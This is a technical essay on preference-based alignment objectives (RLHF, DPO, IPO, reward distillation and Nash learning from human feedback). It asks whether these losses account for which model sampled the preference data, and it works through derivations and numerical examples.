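# Do Preference-Based Alignment Objectives Account for How the Learner Relates to Its Preference Data?

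## How RLHF and DPO use preference data

Preference-based alignment is a training stage in which a language model learns from comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to answer in the preferred way. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. Comparisons are practical because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an excellent one.

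The two dominant methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF fits a separate scoring model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to write responses that earn high scores. DPO fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Christiano and colleagues used RLHF in 2017 to train agents on Atari games, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Both methods are still in use. In September 2026, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still gave the RLHF formulas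 below as the standard ones, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

RLHF and DPO both start from records that contain a prompt, two responses and a label for which response was preferred. These records leave out which model wrote the responses and how that model is related to the one being trained. Critics argue that a training objective should account for this relation in some form. Defenders reply that the standard objectives are already sufficient.

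### The roles in one comparison

For example, a language model, the sampler, might write two responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" One reads "Six minutes, then cold water." The other is a paragraph on egg timers that ends by recommending ten minutes. An annotator, either a person or another model, prefers the short one. This adds one record, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, to the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one.

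Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some projects also ask how strongly the annotator prefers a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers generally reduce the answer to a binary label before training. The preferred response need not be correct, only better than the one it is compared with.

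The sampler, $\mu$, is the model that wrote the two responses. The learner, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. (Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy.) The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model, normally a copy of the learner from before this stage of training, and training limits how far the learner can move from it.

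The sampler is sometimes the learner itself. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the supervised fine-tuned model writes the responses, serves as the reference model, and provides the learner's starting parameters, so the sampler, reference model, and learner are the same model when training starts. More often, the sampler is a related model that is older or newer than the learner. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from supervised models, and some came from models that had already gone through RLHF. The sampler can also be unrelated to the learner. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the winning responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the losing ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so each pair had two samplers.

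### The formulas

Both methods need some account of how labels come about, and both normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x, y)$, and that the chance of the annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

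The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Nobody can observe $r^*$, so RLHF estimates it. The estimate is a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number, and $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Training chooses $\phi$ to minimise

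$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the records in the preference dataset. The bracket contains the log of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's label, so the loss is small when the reward model scores winners well above losers.

RLHF then freezes the reward model and trains the learner to maximise

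$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The subscript has changed because only the prompts $x$ now come from a dataset, while the learner generates the response $y$. Most of the differences between the two methods follow from this change. The second term penalises the learner for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the learner's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If we could replace the estimate $r_\phi$ with the true score $r^*$, the model that maximised this expression would be the target model, $\pi^*$.

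DPO has a single loss, which is easiest to read in two pieces, a score for each response and then the loss built on those scores:

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

The second line differs from the reward-model loss only in replacing RLHF's score $r_\phi(x, y)$ with $s_\theta(x, y)$, which measures how much more probable the response is under the learner than under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity an implicit reward and derive the loss from the RLHF objective. The learner thus serves as the reward model, and DPO drops the stage in which the learner writes a response and receives a score for it.

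### One comparison through a training step

Suppose the reward model currently gives the six-minute answer 0.4 and the egg-timer paragraph 0.9, although the annotator preferred the six-minute answer. The gap is −0.5, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of only 38%, and the loss on this pair is 0.97. The update raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other in proportion to the error, which is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the reward model had already scored the preferred answer far above the other, the update would have been close to zero. The learner has not changed yet. In InstructGPT it was a separate network with up to 175 billion parameters, while the reward model had 6 billion.

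Later, in the reinforcement learning stage, the learner gets a prompt, which may be the egg question or another one. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels. Suppose the learner answers "Boil it for six and a half minutes," which is not in the dataset, and the reward model gives it a score of 1.3. The log-probability of the sentence is −14 under the learner and −18 under the reference model, a difference of 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.4, which leaves a reward of 0.9. Training then makes the sentence more probable if 0.9 is above a baseline and less probable if it is below. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from an additional network that predicts the reward. GRPO, a newer variant, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward. With either algorithm, the original comparison influences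 the learner only through its effect on the reward model.

A DPO step computes how probable the two recorded answers are under the learner and under the reference model, without the learner generating any text. The two models are usually identical at the start, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair in the dataset, regardless of who wrote it. Later in training, the log-probability of the six-minute answer may have risen from −12 to −10 and that of the paragraph fallen from −60 to −63. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, the predicted preference is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. The next update again pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, scaled by $\beta$ times the remaining error of 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause the language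 model to degenerate.

The loss would still be 0.47 if the winner had fallen from −12 to −15 and the loser from −60 to −68, because the difference between the two shifts would still be 5. But the learner would now be less likely to give the good answer than before. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often drop, the loser's by more. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the dataset may contain no evidence about their quality. An RLHF learner that drifted towards such responses would at least produce some of them during training, and the reward model would score them, though perhaps not accurately.

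### Where the sampler enters

Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss contains $\mu$. The two egg answers, with the same label, would produce the same loss and the same update whether the learner or an unrelated model had written them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) lists this as one of DPO's advantages, since it lets developers train on responses that another model generated.

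In the DPO loss, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ represents the sampler only when the reference model and the sampler are the same model. When Rafailov and colleagues had a public dataset but no access to the model that generated it, they first trained a substitute reference model to imitate the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the sampler. They did not change the DPO loss.

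The sampler does its work out of sight, in the choice of pairs. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out the average over the dataset in full, for the case in which the reference model is the sampler. With a general sampler $\mu$ in its place, both losses take the form

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x;\; y_1, y_2 \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\log \sigma(\Delta) + p^*(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)\,\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

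where $\Delta$ is the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$, using the reward model's scores in RLHF and the implicit rewards in DPO. The annotator appears as $p^*$, the model in training appears inside $\Delta$, and the sampler appears only underneath the expectation sign. It decides how often each pair turns up, and so how much each pair counts. A sampler that nearly always writes long paragraphs will produce a dataset full of paragraph against paragraph, and a model fitted to that dataset will have had little practice in judging one-line answers. Theorists study this problem under the name of coverage, and there $\mu$ does appear explicitly, in the ratio between a model's probability for a response and the sampler's.

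In RLHF, the sampler affects the learner indirectly, by determining where the reward model is accurate. The learner may later write very different text. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the learner near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. This safeguard works if the reference model resembles the sampler. If the compared responses came from a very different model, the penalty keeps the learner near the reference model's responses instead of those on which the reward model is accurate.

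PPO's formula is an apparent exception, because it does include the sampler. PPO often takes several update steps on one batch of responses, so by the later steps the learner differs from the version that wrote them. The formula corrects for this with a ratio between the current learner's probability and the older version's. This correction applies only to responses the learner wrote during reinforcement learning, not to the pairs that trained the reward model.

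### On-policy and online

Authors in this literature often treat the on-policy/off-policy and online/offline distinctions as one. Training is on-policy if the current learner wrote the responses it trains on, and off-policy if another model did, including an earlier version of the learner. Training is online if new responses keep arriving while it runs, and offline if the dataset is complete beforehand. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate the two explicitly. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had already objected separately that the feedback in ordinary DPO data is offline, because nobody updates it, and that the responses are off-policy, because another model usually wrote them and the learner changes during training in any case.

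The second half of that complaint implies that no fixed dataset stays on-policy for long. Even if the learner generated every response in it, the first update changes the learner slightly. Lanchantin and colleagues vary how far the data lags behind the learner by generating responses with a copy of the learner that they refresh every $s$ updates. With $s = 1$, the responses always come from the latest learner. With $s = 10$ or $100$, they come from a somewhat stale copy, and with $s = \infty$, the starting model generates them all.

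Training can also be online and off-policy together. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes to save time by generating new responses while the learner is still training on earlier ones, so fresh data arrive continuously and are always slightly out of date. All four combinations exist, though one of them barely:

| | Offline | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy | The first update of a DPO run on pairs that the learner wrote | DPO with $s = 1$; standard RLHF's reinforcement learning stage |
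| Off-policy | DPO on a public dataset from other models | DPO with $s = 10$ or $100$; asynchronous RLHF |

Authors use "online" and "on-policy" in different senses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, treat the two terms as synonyms. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a version of DPO in which the learner repeatedly writes a batch of pairs, has an annotator label them, and trains on that batch. They concede in a footnote that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partially online. According to Lambert, people who build preference datasets use "on-policy" more loosely, to cover responses from the current family of models.

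RLHF is hard to classify as online or offline because its learner trains on fresh responses, but the human comparisons behind the reward model are usually a fixed set. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls RLHF online because it counts the reward model as part of the environment. It notes that other researchers call RLHF offline whenever the reward model stays fixed. The 2019 work on text tried both a fixed set of comparisons and an online variant, in which people kept labelling new samples and the reward model was periodically retrained on them.

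### Four relations a critic may find missing

The complaint that the standard objectives ignore how the learner relates to its data can mean at least four things, and an answer to one may not address the others.

1. *Who wrote the responses.* A record with the learner's own mistake in it and a record with a stranger's mistake look the same to both losses. Zhao and colleagues think authorship important enough to organise their whole survey of post-training around it. The complaint has more force against DPO, whose learner may never train on a word of its own, than against RLHF, whose learner trains on its own text after the reward model is finished.

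2. *How the labels reveal the target model.* Under Bradley–Terry a label is evidence about the gap between two hidden scores. One can instead treat it as evidence about $\pi^*$, the model that training is supposed to recover, and judge the result by how close the learner comes to it. Kim and colleagues adopt this view. They regard it as a stricter notion of alignment than a high average reward, because a model can earn a high reward while its responses collapse into near-copies of one another.

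3. *What the learner can represent.* The standard argument that RLHF and DPO lead to the same place assumes realizability: some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the target model exactly, and some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true scores. Shi and colleagues point out that this often fails in practice, and they cite the 6-billion-parameter reward model beside the 175-billion-parameter learner in InstructGPT as a sign of how unequal the two can be. Neither loss has a term for what lies out of reach.

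4. *How the learner affects later data.* Once collection is online, each update changes which responses the learner will write next, and therefore which comparisons it will learn from. The online DPO loss in Shi and colleagues allows the sampler to depend on the learner but places a stop-gradient on it, an instruction to treat the sampler as a constant when working out the update. The learner's influence on its future data is real, and the update leaves it out. *SAIL* instead describes online alignment as bilevel optimization, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another and the solution of the inner one changes what the outer one should do.

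## The case that the standard objectives suffice

An annotator who compares two answers about boiling eggs judges the text of the answers. If the label depends only on the prompt and the two responses, knowing which model wrote them adds no information about which is better. The sampler determines which pairs the annotator sees, but does not affect the verdict on any given pair. Under four assumptions, RLHF and DPO both lead to the same target model whichever model wrote the responses, so neither needs a term to correct for authorship.

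### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the RLHF objective for an arbitrary reward $r$, and let $\pi$ be any distribution over responses at all, not only one that a particular network can produce. For a single prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The derivation has three steps. The first finds the model that maximises this expression. Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, and rescale so that they sum to one:

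$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad w(x, y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} w(x, y')$$

Writing the reward in terms of $\pi_r$ turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big)$$

Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the only way to raise this value is to shrink the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum, and with the true reward $r^*$ it is the target model $\pi^*$. This is relevant to the complaint that the standard objectives ignore the target model, because if the reward is right, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF already minimises the KL divergence between the learner and the target model.

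Knowing the formula for the optimum doesn't make it easy to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ responses of just twenty tokens. The second step gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now stands alone, and it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The third step substitutes this expression, with $r^*$ and $\pi^*$, into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

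$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s^*(x, y_1) - s^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad s^*(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $s^*$ is DPO's implicit reward, computed for the target model instead of the learner. The true reward $r^*$ no longer appears, and the equation links the annotator's behaviour directly to the target model. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the learner $\pi_\theta$ and choosing $\theta$ to maximise the probability of the recorded labels gives the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and Raheja and Pochhi present this derivation as the standard account.

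Rafailov and colleagues prove that a language model can represent any reward in the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by such an amount produce the same preferences and the same optimal model, so nothing is lost by treating them as one. Each such family of rewards contains exactly one member of this form. Raheja and Pochhi caution that, in practice, this implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is very small.

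### Why the sampler drops out

The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same target, but showing that the sampler does not affect whether they reach it requires a further argument. In both losses, the sampler sets only the weight of each pair. The average loss for a pair is smallest when the model's predicted preference equals the annotator's true preference rate, and a heavier weight does not move that minimum. If a single model minimizes the loss for every pair, changing the weights cannot shift the overall solution.

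Four conditions guarantee that exactly one such model exists and that training can find it:

1. *Bradley–Terry preferences.* Some set of scores reproduces the preference rate of every pair. Otherwise the minima for different pairs conflict, and the weights determine the compromise.
2. *Realizability.* Some setting of the parameters gives the learner those scores.
3. *Enough data.* The share of wins in the dataset matches the annotator's true preference rate.
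4. *Linked comparisons.* A chain of compared pairs connects every response to every other. If annotators compared A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C follows by addition.

Rafailov and colleagues mention the last two only briefly. They write that DPO inherits statistical consistency "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution" and refer the reader to earlier work on the Bradley–Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) are more explicit about a related loss of their own. They prove that its minimum is unique if the sampler and the reference model give positive probability to the same set of responses.

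### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. The reference model strongly favours A, the worst response.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target probability | Implicit reward of the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
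| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.154$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the target probabilities. C has the highest reward but not the highest target probability, because the KL penalty keeps the target close to the reference model. On the RLHF objective, the reference model scores 0.50, a model that always answers C scores −0.30, and the target scores 0.77, which is $\log Z$.

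The implicit rewards differ from the true ones by a constant 0.77, so the gaps between responses are correct. At the target, the learner's predicted preferences match the annotator's actual rates, which are 73% for B over A, 73% for C over B, and 88% for C over A.

If the reference model is also the sampler, about 67% of the pairs with two different responses compare A with B, 22% compare A with C, and 11% compare B with C. An unrelated sampler with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C swaps the A–B and B–C shares. An unrestricted learner, which can assign any three probabilities that sum to one, reaches 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 from either dataset, because the average update from every pair is zero at those probabilities. Dropping the A–C comparisons doesn't change this result, because the A–B labels fix the ratio of B's probability to A's at 1.36, the B–C labels fix the ratio of C's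 to B's at 0.91, and only one distribution has both ratios.

RLHF behaves the same way here. Its reward model recovers the scores 0, 1 and 2, up to a constant, from either dataset, so the reinforcement learning stage has the same optimum.

The result fails if the sampler never writes C. The labels then fix only the ratio of B to A, so the target has the same DPO loss as a model that keeps that ratio but answers C 90% of the time. Azar and colleagues show that their own loss has infinitely many minima in an almost identical case, where the sampler ignores one of three actions. If the sampler writes C even rarely, the problem disappears in the limit of unlimited data, but the estimate for C will be imprecise with a finite dataset.

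### Data from an unknown sampler

Rafailov and colleagues did not know the sampler when they tested DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from a large language model that the dataset doesn't identify. For their substitute reference model, they took Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on the preferred responses alone:

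$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The result served as both the reference model and the learner's starting point, and DPO then ran as usual.

The derivation doesn't strictly need this step, because it holds for any reference model that gives every response some probability. But changing the reference model changes the target, and a model trained to imitate only the winning responses differs from the sampler. If the sampler in the example above has probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the winning responses are A, B and C in proportions 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. Using those proportions as the reference moves the target from 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 to 0.18, 0.38, 0.44. The preferences are then counted twice, once in the reference model and once in the loss. This may be harmless, or even welcome, but it means that which sampler was used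 affects the result through the choice of reference model, even when the loss doesn't depend on it.

The experiments gave the defence some practical support. On the Anthropic data, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the dataset's own preferred responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. For Reddit posts, the summaries in the preference data came from a different but similarly trained model. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. In a third test, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

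These results show that DPO can work well when another model generated the data. They don't show whether the sampler matters, because none of the experiments varied only the sampler. The models were also small by later standards, with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Too few labels

Having enough data is the condition most often violated in practice. Azar and colleagues consider two responses where annotators always prefer the first. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference rate of 100% requires an infinite gap between the two scores. The optimal model then never gives the second response, however large the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is.

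A small sample of preferences is often unanimous even though real preferences rarely are. If annotators prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour it with probability 51%. A pair with a single label, the usual case in preference datasets, always looks unanimous. When Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a learner with three possible responses on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, the probability of A went to one at every penalty strength they tried.

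*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can move nearly all the probability to responses that appear in no pair, a worse outcome than overconfidence in the winners. The result assumes that each response appears in only one pair and that the learner can adjust each response's probability separately. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum whenever the losers' probabilities go to zero and the winners keep some probability, however small. Raising $\beta$ may slow the approach to such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

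In a toy model that ignores word order, training shifts probability from the preferred answer towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes it from the rejected one. If the better of two answers about eggs uses "yolk" more often than the worse one, and no other word differs as much, the favoured string is "yolk yolk yolk". The shift happens faster when the two answers are similar.

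A defender can reply that these examples violate the stated conditions, since one label per pair isn't enough data and pairs with no response in common aren't linked. That defends the derivation, but not the use of DPO on ordinary datasets, which look much more like Fisch and colleagues' example than like the three-response table. RLHF is easier to defend because, as Azar and colleagues observe, reward models in practice are regularised and underfit the labels. Their scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still restrains the learner. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the learner during training.

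Azar and colleagues' repair begins with a more general objective, ΨPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases as the preference rate rises. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, and Bradley–Terry holds, the first term equals the reward of $y$ minus the sampler's average reward. That average is a constant, so the sampler drops out and the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. But the log-odds go to infinity as $q$ approaches one. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead, which can't exceed one. Up to a constant factor, its loss on recorded pairs is

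$$\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^{2}\right]$$

Widening the gap between winner and loser always lowers DPO's loss, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$, so a stronger penalty again keeps the model closer to the reference.

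The repair weakens the argument that the sampler is irrelevant, because IPO maximises the average rate at which the learner's responses beat the sampler's, and that rate depends on the sampler even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's optimum is 0.07, 0.31, 0.63 if the reference model is the sampler, and 0.07, 0.23, 0.70 if the sampler has the reversed probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Fisch and colleagues found a related oddity. If the dataset records that C beat B and B beat A, adding a record that C beat A should increase confidence that C is better than A. Under IPO, it shrinks the gap between them by a third, because IPO sets the same target gap for every recorded pair.

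Fisch and colleagues' own repair, reward distillation, brings back the reward model but still avoids reinforcement learning. They fit a reward model $r$ to the preference dataset in the ordinary way, then train the learner so that its implicit rewards $s_\theta$ have the same gaps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_1, y_2) \sim \rho}\left[\Big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \big[s_\theta(x, y_1) - s_\theta(x, y_2)\big]\Big)^{2}\right]$$

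The pairs are drawn from a distribution $\rho$ and need no labels at this stage. Because the reward model gives finite scores, the objective does not push any probability to zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that an unrestricted learner reaches the RLHF optimum for $r$ under any $\rho$ that covers every prompt and every pair of responses. The defenders' central result therefore holds for distillation, though not for IPO. A more cautious version uses several reward models and optimises for the least favourable one.

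They tested these methods on Reddit summaries after relabelling all the comparisons with a single reward model, which also judged the results. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In the sets where it won half the time or less, contrary to the reward model's tendency to favour longer summaries, every version with distillation beat both DPO and IPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where they introduced no such bias, the cautious version beat the supervised starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2%. If DPO regularly ended up near its degenerate solutions, the difference should have been much larger. Practitioners typically stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, and Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit this kind of overfitting.

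### Preferences that no score can reproduce

More data wouldn't help if Bradley–Terry itself were false. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three annotators, each of whom has a consistent ranking of three responses, K, L and M. One annotator ranks them K > L > M; another, L > M > K; and the third, M > K > L. Two of the three prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K. The group's preferences are therefore cyclic, and no assignment of scores can reproduce them.

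A reward model can still be fitted to these labels, but its scores depend on the sampler. Suppose the sampler nearly always writes L, so that almost every informative pair contains L. K usually beats L, and L usually beats M, so the best fit puts K's score 0.69 above L's and M's 0.69 below. The reward model then predicts that K beats M 80% of the time, when K actually loses two times out of three. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, the target is 57% K, 29% L and 14% M. If the sampler nearly always writes K instead, M gets the largest share, 57%. If it writes all three equally often, the scores are equal and the target is one third each.

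Munos and colleagues prove more generally that if Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce the preferences, changing the sampler can change the fitted scores, even if the new sampler produces the same set of responses and only their frequencies differ. They compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, which depend on the opponents a player has faced. The fitted scores give the correct average win rate for each response against the sampler's responses, but the rates they give for individual pairs may be badly wrong.

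Switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem, because DPO depends on the sampler in the same way as RLHF. Azar and colleagues show that the two methods have the same optimum, even when Bradley–Terry is false, provided that the models are unrestricted and the best-fitting rewards are finite.

Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes both responses as input, instead of scoring each separately, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Each pair has its own estimate, so the estimates don't have to fit a common scale. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the estimate for every pair the sampler can produce equals the true preference rate. It therefore doesn't depend on the sampler, and this result no longer requires the Bradley–Terry assumption. They acknowledge that with finite data or an approximate model the estimates will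 still be better for pairs the sampler produces often, but they expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model.

Without scores there is no reward to maximise, so they also replace the objective. The new target is a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

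where $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the rate at which people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player of a game can do better by changing strategy alone. For K, L and M it is one third each, whichever sampler supplied the training pairs. With a KL penalty added, the equilibrium is always unique.

To approximate it, the learner generates one response and a mixture of the learner and the reference model generates another. The reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the learner's response is better. In a summarisation test judged by PaLM 2 Large, the best version beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't claim this proves their method is superior, because the two systems used different fitted models and they didn't tune either one extensively.

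## Modelling how preferences reveal the target model

The Nash approach replaces the target because no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences. But the target can be disputed even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly and labels are plentiful. RLHF and DPO then lead to the same model, but this agreement doesn't show that the model is desirable. Yun, Kim and colleagues raised this objection in June 2025 in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, now titled *Beyond RLHF* (2025). They start with the ideal model, write a formula for how an annotator's labels depend on it, and use standard statistical methods to derive training objectives from that formula.

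### Three complaints about RLHF

Theorists usually defend RLHF by proving that, with enough data, the learner approaches the model that maximises the RLHF objective under the true reward. Yun and colleagues call this defence a tautology. Such a proof shows that training reaches the optimum of its own objective, and one could prove the same about an objective that nobody had any reason to optimise.

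They also complain that rewards don't appear in the definition of the problem, which is that a developer has comparisons and wants a language model. The method introduces the reward, so maximising it needs to be justified, even though it sounds sensible.

The remaining complaint concerns $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. RLHF looks like an ordinary machine learning objective, with one term that fits the data and a regulariser that keeps the model close to its starting point while data are scarce. In such an objective, the regulariser's influence should shrink to zero as data accumulate. But if $\beta$ goes to zero in RLHF, the optimal model always gives the highest-reward response. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, C already has more than 99.9% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$. If $\beta$ stays positive, the reference model keeps pulling the learner away from what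 the labels support, however many labels there are.

A defender can deny that the KL penalty is a regulariser in this sense. The derivation of DPO showed that RLHF amounts to matching a fixed distribution. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) credit this reading to Korbak and colleagues in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. On this reading, the reference model supplies knowledge that comparisons barely cover, such as grammar, and a developer may want to keep that knowledge however many labels are collected. $\beta$ then sets how far preferences should move the model, and a larger dataset is no reason to change $\beta$.

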